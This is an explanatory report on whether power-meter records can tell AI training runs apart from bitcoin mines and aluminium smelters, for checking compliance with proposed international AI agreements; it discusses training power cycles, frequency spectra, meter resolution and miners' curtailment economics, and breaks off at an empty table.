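# Electrical Load Profiles of AI Training, Cryptocurrency Mining and Heavy Industry: Can They Be Told Apart?

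## Why would anyone try to identify a site from its electricity use?

A load profile is a record of how much power a site draws over time, at a stated time resolution. Utilities have long kept these records to plan supply and bill customers. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have recently proposed also using them to check what very large customers do with their power. AI data centres, bitcoin mines and aluminium smelters can each draw hundreds of megawatts (1 MW is a million watts) at all hours, and they can look much the same on a monthly bill.

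If a country joins an agreement that limits the training of large AI models, an inspector may have to decide whether a declared bitcoin mine that draws up to 200 MW is in fact training them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draw about 130 MW, so 200 MW could power roughly 150,000 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that 100,000 H100s could reach that limit in under three hours.

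A training run is the long computation that sets an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Thousands of chips work on it in sync. They compute, exchange results and start again, often about once a second, and the site's power draw can rise and fall with each cycle. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, which the draft treaty would still permit.

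In a bitcoin mine, machines guess at the answer to a cryptographic puzzle, a process called proof of work. Each machine makes many trillions of guesses a second without having to wait for the others, and a correct guess earns the miner new coins and transaction fees. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners look for cheap power and often shut down when its price rises.

An aluminium smelter runs direct current through a potline, a long series of cells in which the current splits dissolved aluminium oxide into metal and oxygen. The current also keeps the cells hot, so they may freeze solid if the smelter loses power for many hours.

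### Power monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals, five of which list power monitoring as a way to find hidden computing capacity. In one of the five, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) included energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the other side's consent, for instance by obtaining grid data through espionage. They pointed to economists who had compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They also hoped that an inspector could use a data centre's total energy consumption to make a reasonable estimate of the computing it had done. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, later concluded from measurements on Nvidia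 A100 chips that power readings alone put only a weak limit on the amount of hidden computing.

Scher and Thiergart list two separate uses for power readings. "Power grid analysis" means searching a country's grid for undeclared sites. "Power accounting" means comparing a declared data centre's measured draw with what its declared chips should use. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also consider sensors outside the chips at declared data centres, but concede that inferring a chip's behaviour from outside leaves room for circumvention. The supposed mine fits neither use neatly, because its location is known and the dispute is over what it is used for.

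The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues addresses the inspector's problem most directly. They note that the transmission lines feeding a very large load are visible in satellite images, and suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly refitted one as a data centre. For checks between countries, they rate power monitoring "very useful" at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and give it no role below that. They also say that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments can share it more easily.

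Inspecting a site in person takes consent, staff and time. Electricity data would help inspectors choose which of many large sites to enter, and watch for changes between visits, when an owner could swap one kind of machine for another. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre to be unmistakable from the inside, and a trained visitor should be able to tell racks of AI servers from racks of mining machines.

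### Power, energy and the shape of a load

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity. Energy is power added up over time, so a site that draws 200 MW for one hour uses 200 megawatt-hours (MWh). The load factor is a site's average power over some period divided by its peak power in that period. Multiplying a site's maximum demand by its load factor and the number of hours in a year gives an estimate of its yearly consumption. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency for energy, used this method for US cryptocurrency mines in *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). It assumed that mines with a combined maximum demand of 10,275 MW averaged 80% of that, and estimated their consumption at about 70 million MWh a year (10,275 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8).

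Sites with the same total electricity use can behave very differently. The table below shows three invented sites over a 30-day month, with round numbers and no noise.

| Invented site | What it does | Energy in the month | Hourly averages | Ten readings a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smelter | Draws a steady 160 MW | 115,200 MWh | Flat at 160 MW | Flat at 160 MW |
| Mine | Draws 200 MW, but switches off for one hour in every five | 115,200 MWh | 200 MW or zero | 200 MW or zero |
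| Training run | Draws 200 MW for half a second, then 120 MW for half a second | 115,200 MWh | Flat at 160 MW | Swings between 200 and 120 MW |

A monthly bill cannot distinguish the training run, the cryptocurrency mine and the smelter from one another. Hourly readings identify the mine, but the training run and the smelter still look the same. The training run's load factor is 0.8 on the fast meter but 1.0 on the hourly one, because the hourly meter does not record the peak.

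A meter's time resolution depends on how long it averages for each reading and how often it gives one. Averaging shrinks fast swings. If the meter averages over τ seconds, a smooth swing that repeats f times a second keeps a fraction |sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)| of its height. For a swing that repeats once a second, averaging over 0.1 seconds leaves 98% of the height, 0.5 seconds leaves 64%, and 1 second leaves none.

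The second limit is how often the meter takes readings. It needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a cycle, and with fewer it records a false, slower one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a load that repeats 0.9 times a second and a meter that takes one reading a second. In the readings, the load appears to repeat once every ten seconds.

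Engineers look for such repetition with a frequency spectrum, which splits a record into smooth waves and plots the strength of each against its frequency in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. The invented training run is the sum of a constant 160 MW and waves that rise and fall by about 51 MW at 1 Hz, 17 MW at 3 Hz, 10 MW at 5 Hz, and smaller amounts at higher frequencies. These waves appear on the plot as narrow peaks, called spectral lines. The tallest, at 1 Hz, marks the cadence, which is the number of training iterations per second. The smelter has no lines, and the mine's switching appears at the far low-frequency end of the plot, where a cycle takes hours.

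This analysis does not involve the 50 or 60 Hz alternation of the mains, which a power reading averages out. A longer record gives a finer plot, and five minutes of readings can separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart. A real training run gives a blurrier line than the invented example because its iterations do not all take the same time.

### How little the size of a load settles

A declared mine of 200 MW is plausible. In February 2024 the EIA reported that it had identified 137 mining sites in the United States and knew the maximum demand of 101 of them, which came to about 10,275 MW. That total is usually quoted as if it covered all 137. The 101 sites average about 100 MW each, so the inspector's site would be large but not odd. The often repeated figure of "up to 500 MW" refers to two mines in Rockdale, Texas, whose operators gave that as the most each might need. The agency's staff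 gathered these figures from company reports, the trade press, news articles and miners' letters to members of Congress, not from meter readings.

There is also no official register for checking an American owner's declaration. The EIA planned a compulsory monthly survey of cryptocurrency miners from February through July 2024 but discontinued it. In April, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed better counting and tracking of mines as one option for the federal government.

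The two mines at Rockdale stand on the site of a former aluminium smelter. Connect CRE's *Riot Signs AMD to Enormous Lease Agreement at Former Alcoa Plant Site* traces the land of one company mining there, Riot Platforms, to the aluminium producer Alcoa. Riot has a 700 MW grid connection at Rockdale and plans to convert all of it over time for data-centre tenants, according to The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026). In August Riot Platforms (2026) announced a 20-year lease with an unnamed leading AI developer for 191 MW of computing equipment.

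The Rockdale site has gone from smelting to mining and is now converting to AI, at almost exactly the scale of the inspector's case, though nobody there hid anything. A declaration that was true when the owner signed it could become false within a few years without any change in maximum demand.

A load can also be missing from the utility's records. EIA mentions a Pennsylvania cryptocurrency mine that takes its power directly from the nuclear plant next door, an ordinary commercial arrangement. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly simple way to hide a data centre of any size from power monitoring.

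### Two claims that seem to conflict

Researchers writing in 2026 seem to disagree about whether a power record can reveal AI at all, but their claims depend on the size of the facility. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a facility drawing 100 kilowatts, about 100 H100-equivalents, may have "no externally distinguishing power signature", since it disappears among millions of ordinary commercial customers. In their account, a facility of 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, is plainly visible to the utility but blends in with mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills and other data centres. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size. At 200 MW there are fewer similar loads, but they still include mines and smelters.

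Their analysis also assumes that the investigator has the utility's records, which requires the utility's cooperation, and searches them for a high, flat load that hardly changes between day and night. They do not consider how the load changes within a second. Their conclusion seems right for that kind of search, and the invented smelter and training run above show why.

Kimpson and colleagues used a different instrument and reached the opposite result, reporting that software can detect training from a single meter where a whole facility takes its power. They assume that the verifier owns the meter, that the operator cannot tamper with it, and that it takes at least two readings a second. They set no minimum size in megawatts, because detection in their model depends on how large the power swing from training is compared with everything else behind the meter. But they simulated every facility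 in the study, and the innocent explanation they tested against was inference. They did not include bitcoin mines or smelters.

Both claims can hold because one is about picking an unknown site out of a utility's customer records, and the other is about testing a known site with a fast instrument on its supply. In April, Ansari (2026) argued in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power readings alone cannot separate AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured how often such a test would raise a false alarm. The simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, published in October, gives a false-alarm rate for inference only. An inspector checking a declared cryptocurrency mine would need the false-alarm rate for mining machines, measured at actual sites, and neither the simulation nor Koopmanschap and Barten's survey provides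 it.

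## Why does the power drawn by AI training rise and fall?

An AI chip draws close to its rated power, the most its maker intends it to draw for long, when it multiplies large matrices, and a small fraction of that when it waits for data. The chips in a training run compute and wait together, so their changes in power add up instead of cancelling, and they reach the wires that feed the site.

### One iteration, step by step

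An iteration starts with the forward pass, in which each chip runs its share of a small batch of training data through the model to compute predictions. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the model and calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. These corrections are called gradients. Because each chip has worked on different data, the chips exchange and combine their gradients, then each chip uses the result to update its parameters. No chip can begin the next iteration until the exchange is complete.

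Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power drawn by individual Nvidia chips every 100 milliseconds during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The forward pass drew a short burst of high power. The backward pass lasted longer and its power varied more, which is consistent with a typical layer of the model needing one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The main runs used four chips each, so they show the computing well but little of the long-distance exchange of data in a large job. The chips' own sensors also smooth out very short peaks.

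Many runs split each batch into smaller pieces and repeat the two passes several times before each update, which adds a faster ripple to the main cycle. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 30 Hz for fast fluctuations within the computing phase.

Power falls during the gradient exchange because the chips' arithmetic units are idle. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to computation ending, not to communication starting. Engineers can therefore reduce the drop by overlapping the two. A chip finishes the gradients for the model's last layers first, and it can send those while it computes the rest. The chip is then idle only for the part of the exchange that continues after the computation ends. In *Provisioning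 to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) trace the power swings at a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to this leftover communication.

The update takes little arithmetic compared with the two passes and mostly moves numbers in and out of memory. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) places it in the low-power part of the cycle, linking system-wide drops in power to the moments when chips share updates, write new parameters to memory or load the next batch of data.

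### Recordings from large jobs

Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published a recording of the power drawn by racks of H100 servers during a large training job. The chips ran near their rated power while computing and could fall close to idle power while exchanging data. Such swings can occur from about one second to tens of seconds apart, depending on the size of the job. In this recording, most of the energy in the frequency spectrum lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz.

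The power drawn by a single training run can rise and fall at more than one frequency. In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) tested a power-smoothing device on a trace based on the same recording. They found that the largest dips in the trace came about 22 seconds apart. These dips produce a peak near 0.045 Hz, far below the frequency that a detector would probably look for first.

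Newkirk and colleagues analysed power readings from eight H100 servers that were fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion parameters. The readings form a square wave. Some drops occurred on all eight servers at once, and others only on a single server that was waiting for results. Servers training an image classifier drew almost flat power. The image-training readings came about two seconds apart, which is too far apart to show any cycle shorter than four seconds, so they are good evidence that image training lacks slow swings but weak evidence about fast ones.

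### Models of the cycle

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, reduce each training iteration to two levels of power to simplify the load for grid simulations. Each job has a cadence f₀, drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Iteration i lasts 1 / (f₀(1 + ξᵢ)) seconds, where ξᵢ is a random number with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, so durations typically vary by about 10%. The job draws its nominal power P while computing, which takes 55 to 80% of the iteration, and an average of 0.7P for the rest. Both levels shift at random between iterations, by about 5% of P, and power also fluctuates by smaller amounts within each phase.

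Ko and Zhu took these values from published measurements and profiling studies of other systems because no recordings from the newest sites were public. In their variant for fine-tuning, the power swings are slower and much deeper, with a frequency of 0.3 to 0.7 Hz and a drop of 80%.

The share of each cycle spent computing affects how clearly the cycle shows in a spectrum. If a load swings by A between two levels and spends a share D of each cycle at the upper one, the spectral line at h times the cycle frequency has a height of (2A / πh) × |sin(πhD)|. For example, a job that draws 100 MW for two thirds of each second and 70 MW for the remaining third produces a line 16.5 MW high at 1 Hz, one 8.3 MW high at 2 Hz, and none at 3 Hz. If computing fills 80% of the cycle instead, the 1 Hz line shrinks to 11.2 MW, though the swing is still 30 MW.

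Uneven iteration times widen each line in the power spectrum. If iteration times vary independently by 10%, the line of a job that runs one iteration per second is about 0.06 Hz wide. This is about twenty times the frequency resolution of a five-minute recording, so a longer recording would not narrow the line.

*A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (Chaudhary, Bera and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels instead of two. A semi-Markov model moves between states at random and stays in each for a random time. The five states are full computation, lighter computation while some chips wait, a short gap between iterations, the gradient exchange and the checkpoint. In a typical job, an iteration lasts 3 seconds, including just under 0.6 seconds for the exchange. Exchanges in a measured rack lasted about 0.65 seconds. During the exchange, the servers fall to their idle power,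 88% below their power at full computation. That drop is almost three times the one Ko and Zhu assume for training.

### Is the exchange a dip or a spike?

Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite pattern in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*. SCADA is the control system through which grid operators receive readings from substations. They write that the exchange causes a brief but large power spike as the chips saturate the network, and cite Choukse and colleagues among their sources for this. They tested their detector on synthetic loads in a grid simulator.

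Choukse and colleagues report the opposite from a production job, with power falling during the exchange. The semi-Markov model, which shares several authors with the SCADA study, also has power at its lowest then. Network equipment could not make up for a deep fall in the chips' power, even if it went from nothing to full power during each exchange. Ardestani and colleagues put the network linking the chips at 8 to 9% of their site's power, while the chips take more than 70% of a rack's.

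The measurements show that power dips during the exchange, sometimes followed by a brief spike when computing resumes. Chips can then exceed their rated power for around 50 milliseconds, although a rack's power supplies usually absorb the excess. In the SCADA study's simulation, the exchange also lasts 10 to 30 seconds, far longer than the measured 0.65 seconds, so the simulation is a poor guide to what one iteration looks like.

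### Checkpoints, failures, starts and stops

A long training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state, so that a fault does not destroy days of work. Wang and colleagues saw computation largely stop during each save and power drop to a plateau near the level of a mostly idle chip. In the semi-Markov model, a checkpoint occurs every 10 to 20 minutes, lasts 30 to 180 seconds and cuts a server's power to 40% of its working average. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise describes steep drops lasting tens of seconds. Dips this long show up even on meters that are much too slow to follow a single training iteration.

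Failures also cause power to drop. When one chip breaks, the others cannot complete the exchange, so they wait until the operator's software removes the faulty machine and restarts the job from the last checkpoint. Jensen and colleagues write that checkpoints, restarts, faults and stalled exchanges cause large, often unpredictable drops every few minutes. They give no separate rate for failures, and checkpoints may account for many of these drops. Power can fall as far during a failure as during an exchange, but it stays low until the repair and restart are complete.

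Power also rises in stages when training restarts. Wang and colleagues found two plateaus at the beginning of each run, one while the programs started and another while they prepared the chips. In the image-classifier run that Newkirk and colleagues examined, each server drew about 2.5 kW for roughly a minute before its power rose to 5.8 kW. At the end of a job, all the chips go idle together. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* shows power rising steeply at the start, cycling sharply many times and falling steeply at the end.

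A job's power draw changes most when the job starts or stops, which may happen only a few times in a run lasting weeks, apart from restarts. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 language models reported swings on the order of tens of megawatts when chips all waited for a data exchange or checkpoint to finish, or when a whole job started or stopped.

### Why published depths range from 30% to 95%

Authors quote very different figures for how far power falls, partly because they describe different things.

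| Source | What falls | Size of the fall | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and Zhu | Training load | 30% on average | Model, values from earlier studies |
| Krajacic and colleagues | Data-centre load | 50% | Square wave fitted to a recorded trace |
| Newkirk and colleagues | One H100 server, full stress to idle | 79% | Measured limits |
| Jensen and colleagues | H100 chips | 80% | Published recording |
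| Chaudhary and colleagues | One server | 88% | Model |
| Jensen and colleagues | Large clusters | 80 to 95% | Drawn from other publications |

The hardware limits how far the power can fall. An H100 has a rated power of 700 W and idles at about 100 W, according to the parameters in *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), so the chip's own power can fall by 86%. The server's processors, memory and fans also keep running. Newkirk and colleagues report 8.4 kW for an eight-chip server under full stress and 1.8 kW at idle, a fall of 79%. A cluster of such servers therefore cannot cut its power by 95% while switched on. The limits differ between chips, and Wang and colleagues measured steeper changes in power on the H100 and H200 than on earlier models.

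The percentage fall is smaller still at the facility meter, which also measures the power used for cooling. Krajacic and colleagues put servers at 60 to 90% of a data centre's consumption, and most of the rest goes to cooling. In the semi-Markov model, cooling equipment takes a minute or two to respond, so its power draw stays almost constant through a one-second cycle. A 79% fall in server power would then be a 47 to 71% fall at the meter, and a 30% fall would be 18 to 27%.

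The measured size of the swings also depends on how the meter averages. Meta's standard rack readings are one-second averages, so a regular 1 Hz cycle disappears from them entirely, according to the formula in the previous section. Jensen and colleagues designed their device around the deepest dips in a trace, whereas Ko and Zhu wanted the average dip.

The remaining difference is probably due to how much each job overlaps communication with computing, which can make power use vary greatly between two jobs on the same H100s. Newkirk and colleagues include a 57-minute training job on 64 servers in which the standard deviation of a server's power was about 10% of its mean. If power had dropped by 80% for a third of every cycle, the figure would have been about 50%. Either the job's dips were much shallower or shorter, or the two-second meter averaged some of them away. An inspector should therefore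 treat 80% as close to the largest drop an H100 site's servers could show during an exchange, and expect considerably smaller drops from a well-tuned run.

### Chips that move in step

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the power drawn by each swings by 400 W, for example between 300 and 700 W. If all the chips rise and fall together, the site's load swings by 100,000 × 400 W, or 40 MW. If each chip follows its own schedule, some rise while others fall, and most of the changes cancel out. The sum of independent variations grows with the square root of their number, so the typical swing is 400 W × √100,000, or about 0.13 MW. This is 316 times smaller, though the chips do the same amount of work. At a site drawing 130 MW, the swing is 31% of the load when the chips move together and 0.1% when they move independently.

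Even a weak correlation between chips' power draws can make their total power vary much more. If N loads vary by the same amount s and every pair has a correlation ρ, their sum typically varies by s × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ). For 100,000 chips, raising the correlation from 0 to just 0.001 increases the typical variation from 0.13 to 1.3 MW.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* assumes a larger swing of 667 W per chip, which covers the full range from idle to rated power plus losses in the power supplies. For 100,000 chips, that gives 66.7 MW. The 40 MW example is more cautious because it assumes a shallower dip, but both figures are calculations rather than measurements.

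Measurements support the in-step rule at smaller scales. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports that when a 70-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned, the standard deviation of total power rose in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers' power had varied independently, it would have risen with the square root of that number. Choukse and colleagues describe the same proportional growth for large production jobs.

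Small timing differences between chips smooth out the fast changes in power within an iteration but barely reduce the main cycle. Ardestani and colleagues found that power peaks across Meta's chips and racks occurred milliseconds apart. If the timing errors had a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, a 1 Hz swing would keep more than 99% of its height when the chips' power was added together, while a 20 Hz ripple would keep only about 45%.

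Unlike AI training, ordinary data centres have a fairly steady total load, because their servers' sudden changes in power draw happen at different times (Uptime Institute, *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, 2025).

### Several jobs on one site

An operator may split the same 100,000 chips among ten jobs of 10,000, each of which swings by 4 MW. If the jobs run independently, their total typically swings by 4 MW × √10, or about 13 MW, instead of 40 MW. The total is also less regular. Two jobs at 1.00 and 1.05 Hz drift in and out of alignment every 20 seconds, so their combined swing grows and shrinks. Dividing the chips does not remove the rhythm, however, because the jobs can still appear as separate lines in a frequency spectrum if their frequencies differ enough.

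Separate jobs might also synchronize by accident. In *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, Le Roux Tardif (2026) uses theory and simulation to study jobs that share a power limit. When total demand nears the limit, the control system slows whichever chips are computing, which usually pushes the jobs' peaks apart. But if the control system reacts more than half a cycle late, it pulls the peaks together, and the swing in the jobs' total power then grows in proportion to the number of jobs. Jobs with nearly identical iteration times are the most prone to this, and in some simulations they stayed synchronized from then on.

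No one has yet shown this at a real site. Meta's power-limiting system averages its readings over seven seconds before it acts, which would filter out nearly all of a one-second cycle and leave little to synchronize the jobs. Operators can also stagger jobs so that fewer of their peaks coincide, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes.

Over hours, jobs starting and finishing affect power draw more than the training iteration does. The semi-Markov model by Chaudhary and colleagues includes a scheduler that gives each job between 1 and 256 servers. Some jobs typically last about an hour and others about twelve. More servers are busy in the afternoon than at night, and changes in the number of busy servers account for most of the variation in minute-by-minute readings. The model closely matched the average power of a shared facility but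 was somewhat less accurate for the ratio of peak to average power. A site devoted to one training run for months would lack the daily pattern, so its hourly record would be flatter than a busy commercial data centre's and closer to a smelter's.

### Why inference has no steady cadence

Inference also alternates between high and low power. A chip first processes a user's whole request at once, in a short burst of heavy computing. It then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes longer and draws less power because the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The length of this cycle depends on the request, and requests vary in length and arrive at irregular times.

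Across 405 inference runs, Wang and colleagues found that the pattern of request arrivals affected the power trace more than any other factor. Sparse or bursty requests let the chips drop to idle between requests, which widened the range of power from about 20 W to 1,100 W and made the steepest changes about twenty times steeper. A single busy server's power can therefore swing as sharply as that of a server in a training run. At a large inference site, however, nothing makes all the servers swing at the same moment, because a server answering one user need not wait for a server answering another. Where smaller groups of servers work on a request together, Krajacic and colleagues expect correspondingly smaller swings.

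*Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) shows how much a fleet's total power swing depends on its servers running independently. The study simulates a fleet of 10,000 inference servers from 100 recorded runs, each starting at a random point. In an earlier version, the recordings included the few seconds when a server warms up. Those ramps coincided across the fleet and exaggerated its total swing, so the revised study removes them. The random starting points are an assumption that would not hold if a real fleet restarted all at once.

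Inference can also make power rise and fall regularly in the laboratory. When Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of equally long requests running on a server, the requests started and finished together, and the next group then replaced them. Power rose and fell with a period close to the time one request took. An operator working through many similar requests could come close to these conditions on each server. But to produce a pattern like training's at the facility meter, the operator would also have to keep thousands of servers synchronized, which there is no reason to do in ordinary inference.

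## What does a bitcoin mine look like on the meter?

A bitcoin mine is even less likely than an inference site to draw power in a rhythm. To make each guess, a machine takes a proposed block of transactions, adds a number it can vary, and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable 256-bit number. If the output falls below a target set by the network, the miner wins the block. Cai, Sadali and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining*, model each hash as a lottery ticket whose chance of winning does not depend on any other ticket, so the machines have no results to exchange. Each guess also uses the same amount of electricity whether it wins or loses.

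### Why the load is flat from second to second

A 100 MW mine whose machines draw 3.5 kW each would have about 28,600 of them. If each machine's power fluctuates independently by 5%, or 175 W, then by the square-root rule from the previous section, the total typically varies by 175 W × √28,600, or about 0.03 MW (0.03% of the load). A 100 MW training job with the 30% dip that Ko and Zhu assume would swing by 30 MW, a thousand times as much. The 5% is only an illustration, but even 20% fluctuations would typically move the mine's total by only 0.12 MW.

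The machines' power supplies also help keep the load steady. *Electromagnetic Transient Model of Cryptocurrency Mining Loads for Low-Voltage Ride Through Assessment* (2023) models them as constant-power loads, which draw more current when the voltage sags slightly, so their power stays the same. The study checked its model of how the supplies respond to voltage sags against laboratory tests of an S19, a common mining machine.

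This is good evidence about single machines and a strong argument about whole mines, but it doesn't include a recording of a mine. The Texas records discussed below are hourly or five-minute readings, which would average out any one-second rhythm. An inspector would want at least a few fast recordings from mines known to be genuine.

### What could make the machines move together

The calculation fails if something affects all the machines at once. This happens whenever a miner anywhere on the bitcoin network finds a block, because all the others then have to start on the next one. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds between blocks in late November. A machine can keep hashing the old block until new work arrives, so its power draw need not fall. Any small dip would come at random intervals and so produce no spectral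 line.

Most large miners get their work from a pool, a service that combines many miners' computing power and shares out the rewards. If the pool's servers fail, all the machines using it can run out of work at about the same time. Operators usually give their machines the addresses of backup pools, so the meter would probably show power use drop once and then recover.

An operator can also send a command to every machine through its control software. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) write in *Large Loads*, a report for a task force of the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers, that most mines cut their demand on request this way. They write that a mine takes between 20 seconds and 20 minutes to go from 1% to 100% of its load. Even at the fastest rate, a full off-and-on cycle would take about 40 seconds (0.025 Hz), far longer than a typical training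 iteration. Commands could perhaps make smaller swings faster, but an honest miner would gain nothing from such swings.

Cooling draws too little power to change a mine's load much. Some miners told the task force that their sites use only about 4% more electricity than the computing equipment alone, so on a 100 MW site everything except the mining machines draws just under 4 MW. Hot weather makes fans across the site work harder, but their load changes over minutes or hours.

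A cooling failure can shut down the entire mine. Meier and colleagues describe a facility that tripped offline three times because the drives controlling its cooling could not tolerate a 60% voltage drop in one phase of the supply. The mining machines are sensitive too. In a laboratory test cited in the report, an S19 Pro survived a complete loss of voltage for only 9.5 milliseconds, a little over half of one mains cycle in the United States. For similar reasons, many Texas mines have dropped offline together after grid disturbances. The resulting drop in load is far larger than a swing from AI training, but it happens once, and other instruments on the grid will have recorded the disturbance that caused it.

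Electrical controls are the most likely source of a false rhythm. Meier and colleagues warn that the power electronics at mines, as at data centres, can cause oscillations. Kimpson and colleagues found a small oscillation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in the power of a single Nvidia A100 chip and traced it to the chip's power management. They expect such oscillations to mostly cancel across many chips, since each controller acts independently. Controllers that respond to the same grid voltage might be less independent, so a mine on a weak part of the grid could show a spectral line unrelated to computing.

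### Steady for weeks, then off for an afternoon

Over hours and months, a mine's load can vary because each guess is independent of the others. *Energy Demand, Infrastructure Needs and Environmental Impacts of Cryptocurrency Mining* (Voica, Panait and Iacob, 2026) points out that a machine that stops has no unfinished work to lose. A miner can therefore switch off whenever the electricity is worth more than the bitcoin it would produce.

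Texas has the best public data on bitcoin mines' demand, because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has to forecast it. *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) puts the observed cryptocurrency load at 3,700 MW in February 2025, against 1,400 MW for other data centres. That August, S. Morris of ERCOT presented a chart of the mines' demand from 1 January to 23 July 2025. Meier and colleagues reproduce it as evidence that demand varies little under normal grid conditions, when mine owners want to run as much as possible, but they add that high prices and tight supply can lead to cuts. The chart covers less than half of the period from June to September, when Texas miners cut their demand most.

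According to Butler, load usually varies little during the day from October to May, with occasional large cuts around sunset, when solar output falls and prices can spike. From June to September, dramatic reductions can begin earlier in the afternoon. Even then the pattern is irregular, since miners cut much less on days when they do not expect high statewide demand.

Majumder, Aravena and Xie (2024), in *An Econometric Analysis of Large Flexible Cryptocurrency-mining Consumers in Electricity Markets*, analysed hourly demand in 2022 from a part of Texas where large mines made up most of the measured load. Demand averaged 371 MW, with a standard deviation of 71 MW. It was near the top of its range in most hours and far lower in a few. In summer, the mines' daytime demand tended to fall as the temperature rose (a correlation of −0.40), while statewide demand rose (0.89). At night, when prices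 matter less, the mines drew slightly more in warm weather, presumably for cooling.

These totals combine several mines. ESIG's *Integrating Large Flexible Loads* presents ERCOT data on 18 large flexible sites from October 2022 to August 2023. Some sites cut their demand in nearly every high-price interval, and others did so much less often. A single mine's record should therefore have sharper steps than the state's total, and the total is a poor guide to any one site.

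The steps in a mine's load are large. Some operators told the ESIG task force that they prefer to cut no more than 80% of their load but can cut 95% if necessary, and environmental controls may need only 1 to 2%. A mine drawing 200 MW would fall to 40 MW with an 80% cut and 10 MW with a 95% cut. Some facilities need several hours' notice. After a cut, a mine can typically return to normal within 20 minutes, as its cooling comes back. These figures are what operators say their sites can do, and an inspector could compare them with the cuts in a site's own record.

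The size of a site's grid connection is a less useful comparison, because a site with a 200 MW connection may go years without drawing 200 MW. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues studied meter data from 54 Texas data centres, 13 of them cryptocurrency mines. Among the sites with the longest records, the average daily peak was about 20% of the approved connection for the first 1,000 days and rose to 30% after five and a half years. These figures combine all types of site, so mines alone may differ.

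### The shutdown price

A miner who buys power at the market price should switch a machine off in any hour when its electricity costs more than it earns. The break-even electricity price depends on the machine's efficiency and on the hashprice, which is the daily revenue from one petahash per second (PH/s), or 10¹⁵ guesses a second.

Let H be the hashprice in dollars and e the machine's efficiency in joules per terahash, which is the energy it needs for 10¹² guesses. Equipment with a combined speed of 1 PH/s then draws e kilowatts and uses 24e kilowatt-hours a day. The shutdown price in dollars per megawatt-hour is

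1,000 × H / (24 × e).

The network's difficulty setting determines how much bitcoin a given amount of computing earns. At the setting in force from 27 November, finding a block took about 6.23 × 10²³ guesses on average. Equipment running at 1 PH/s makes 8.64 × 10¹⁹ guesses a day, so it would find an average of 0.000139 blocks a day. Each block pays 3.125 bitcoins, so the equipment would earn 0.000433 bitcoins a day, or 0.000436 with transaction fees. BTC Mining Markets reports the same figures. Multiplying these daily earnings by the price of bitcoin gives H.

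*Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) gives H as $19.04 on 6 December and compares two machines made by Bitmain. The newer S21 XP makes 270 trillion guesses a second and draws 3,645 W, so e is 13.5 joules per terahash. Its shutdown price is 1,000 × 19.04 / (24 × 13.5), or about $59 per MWh. The older S19K Pro has an e of 23 and a shutdown price of $34 per MWh.

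| 2026 | Revenue per PH/s per day | Shutdown price, S21 XP | Shutdown price, S19K Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
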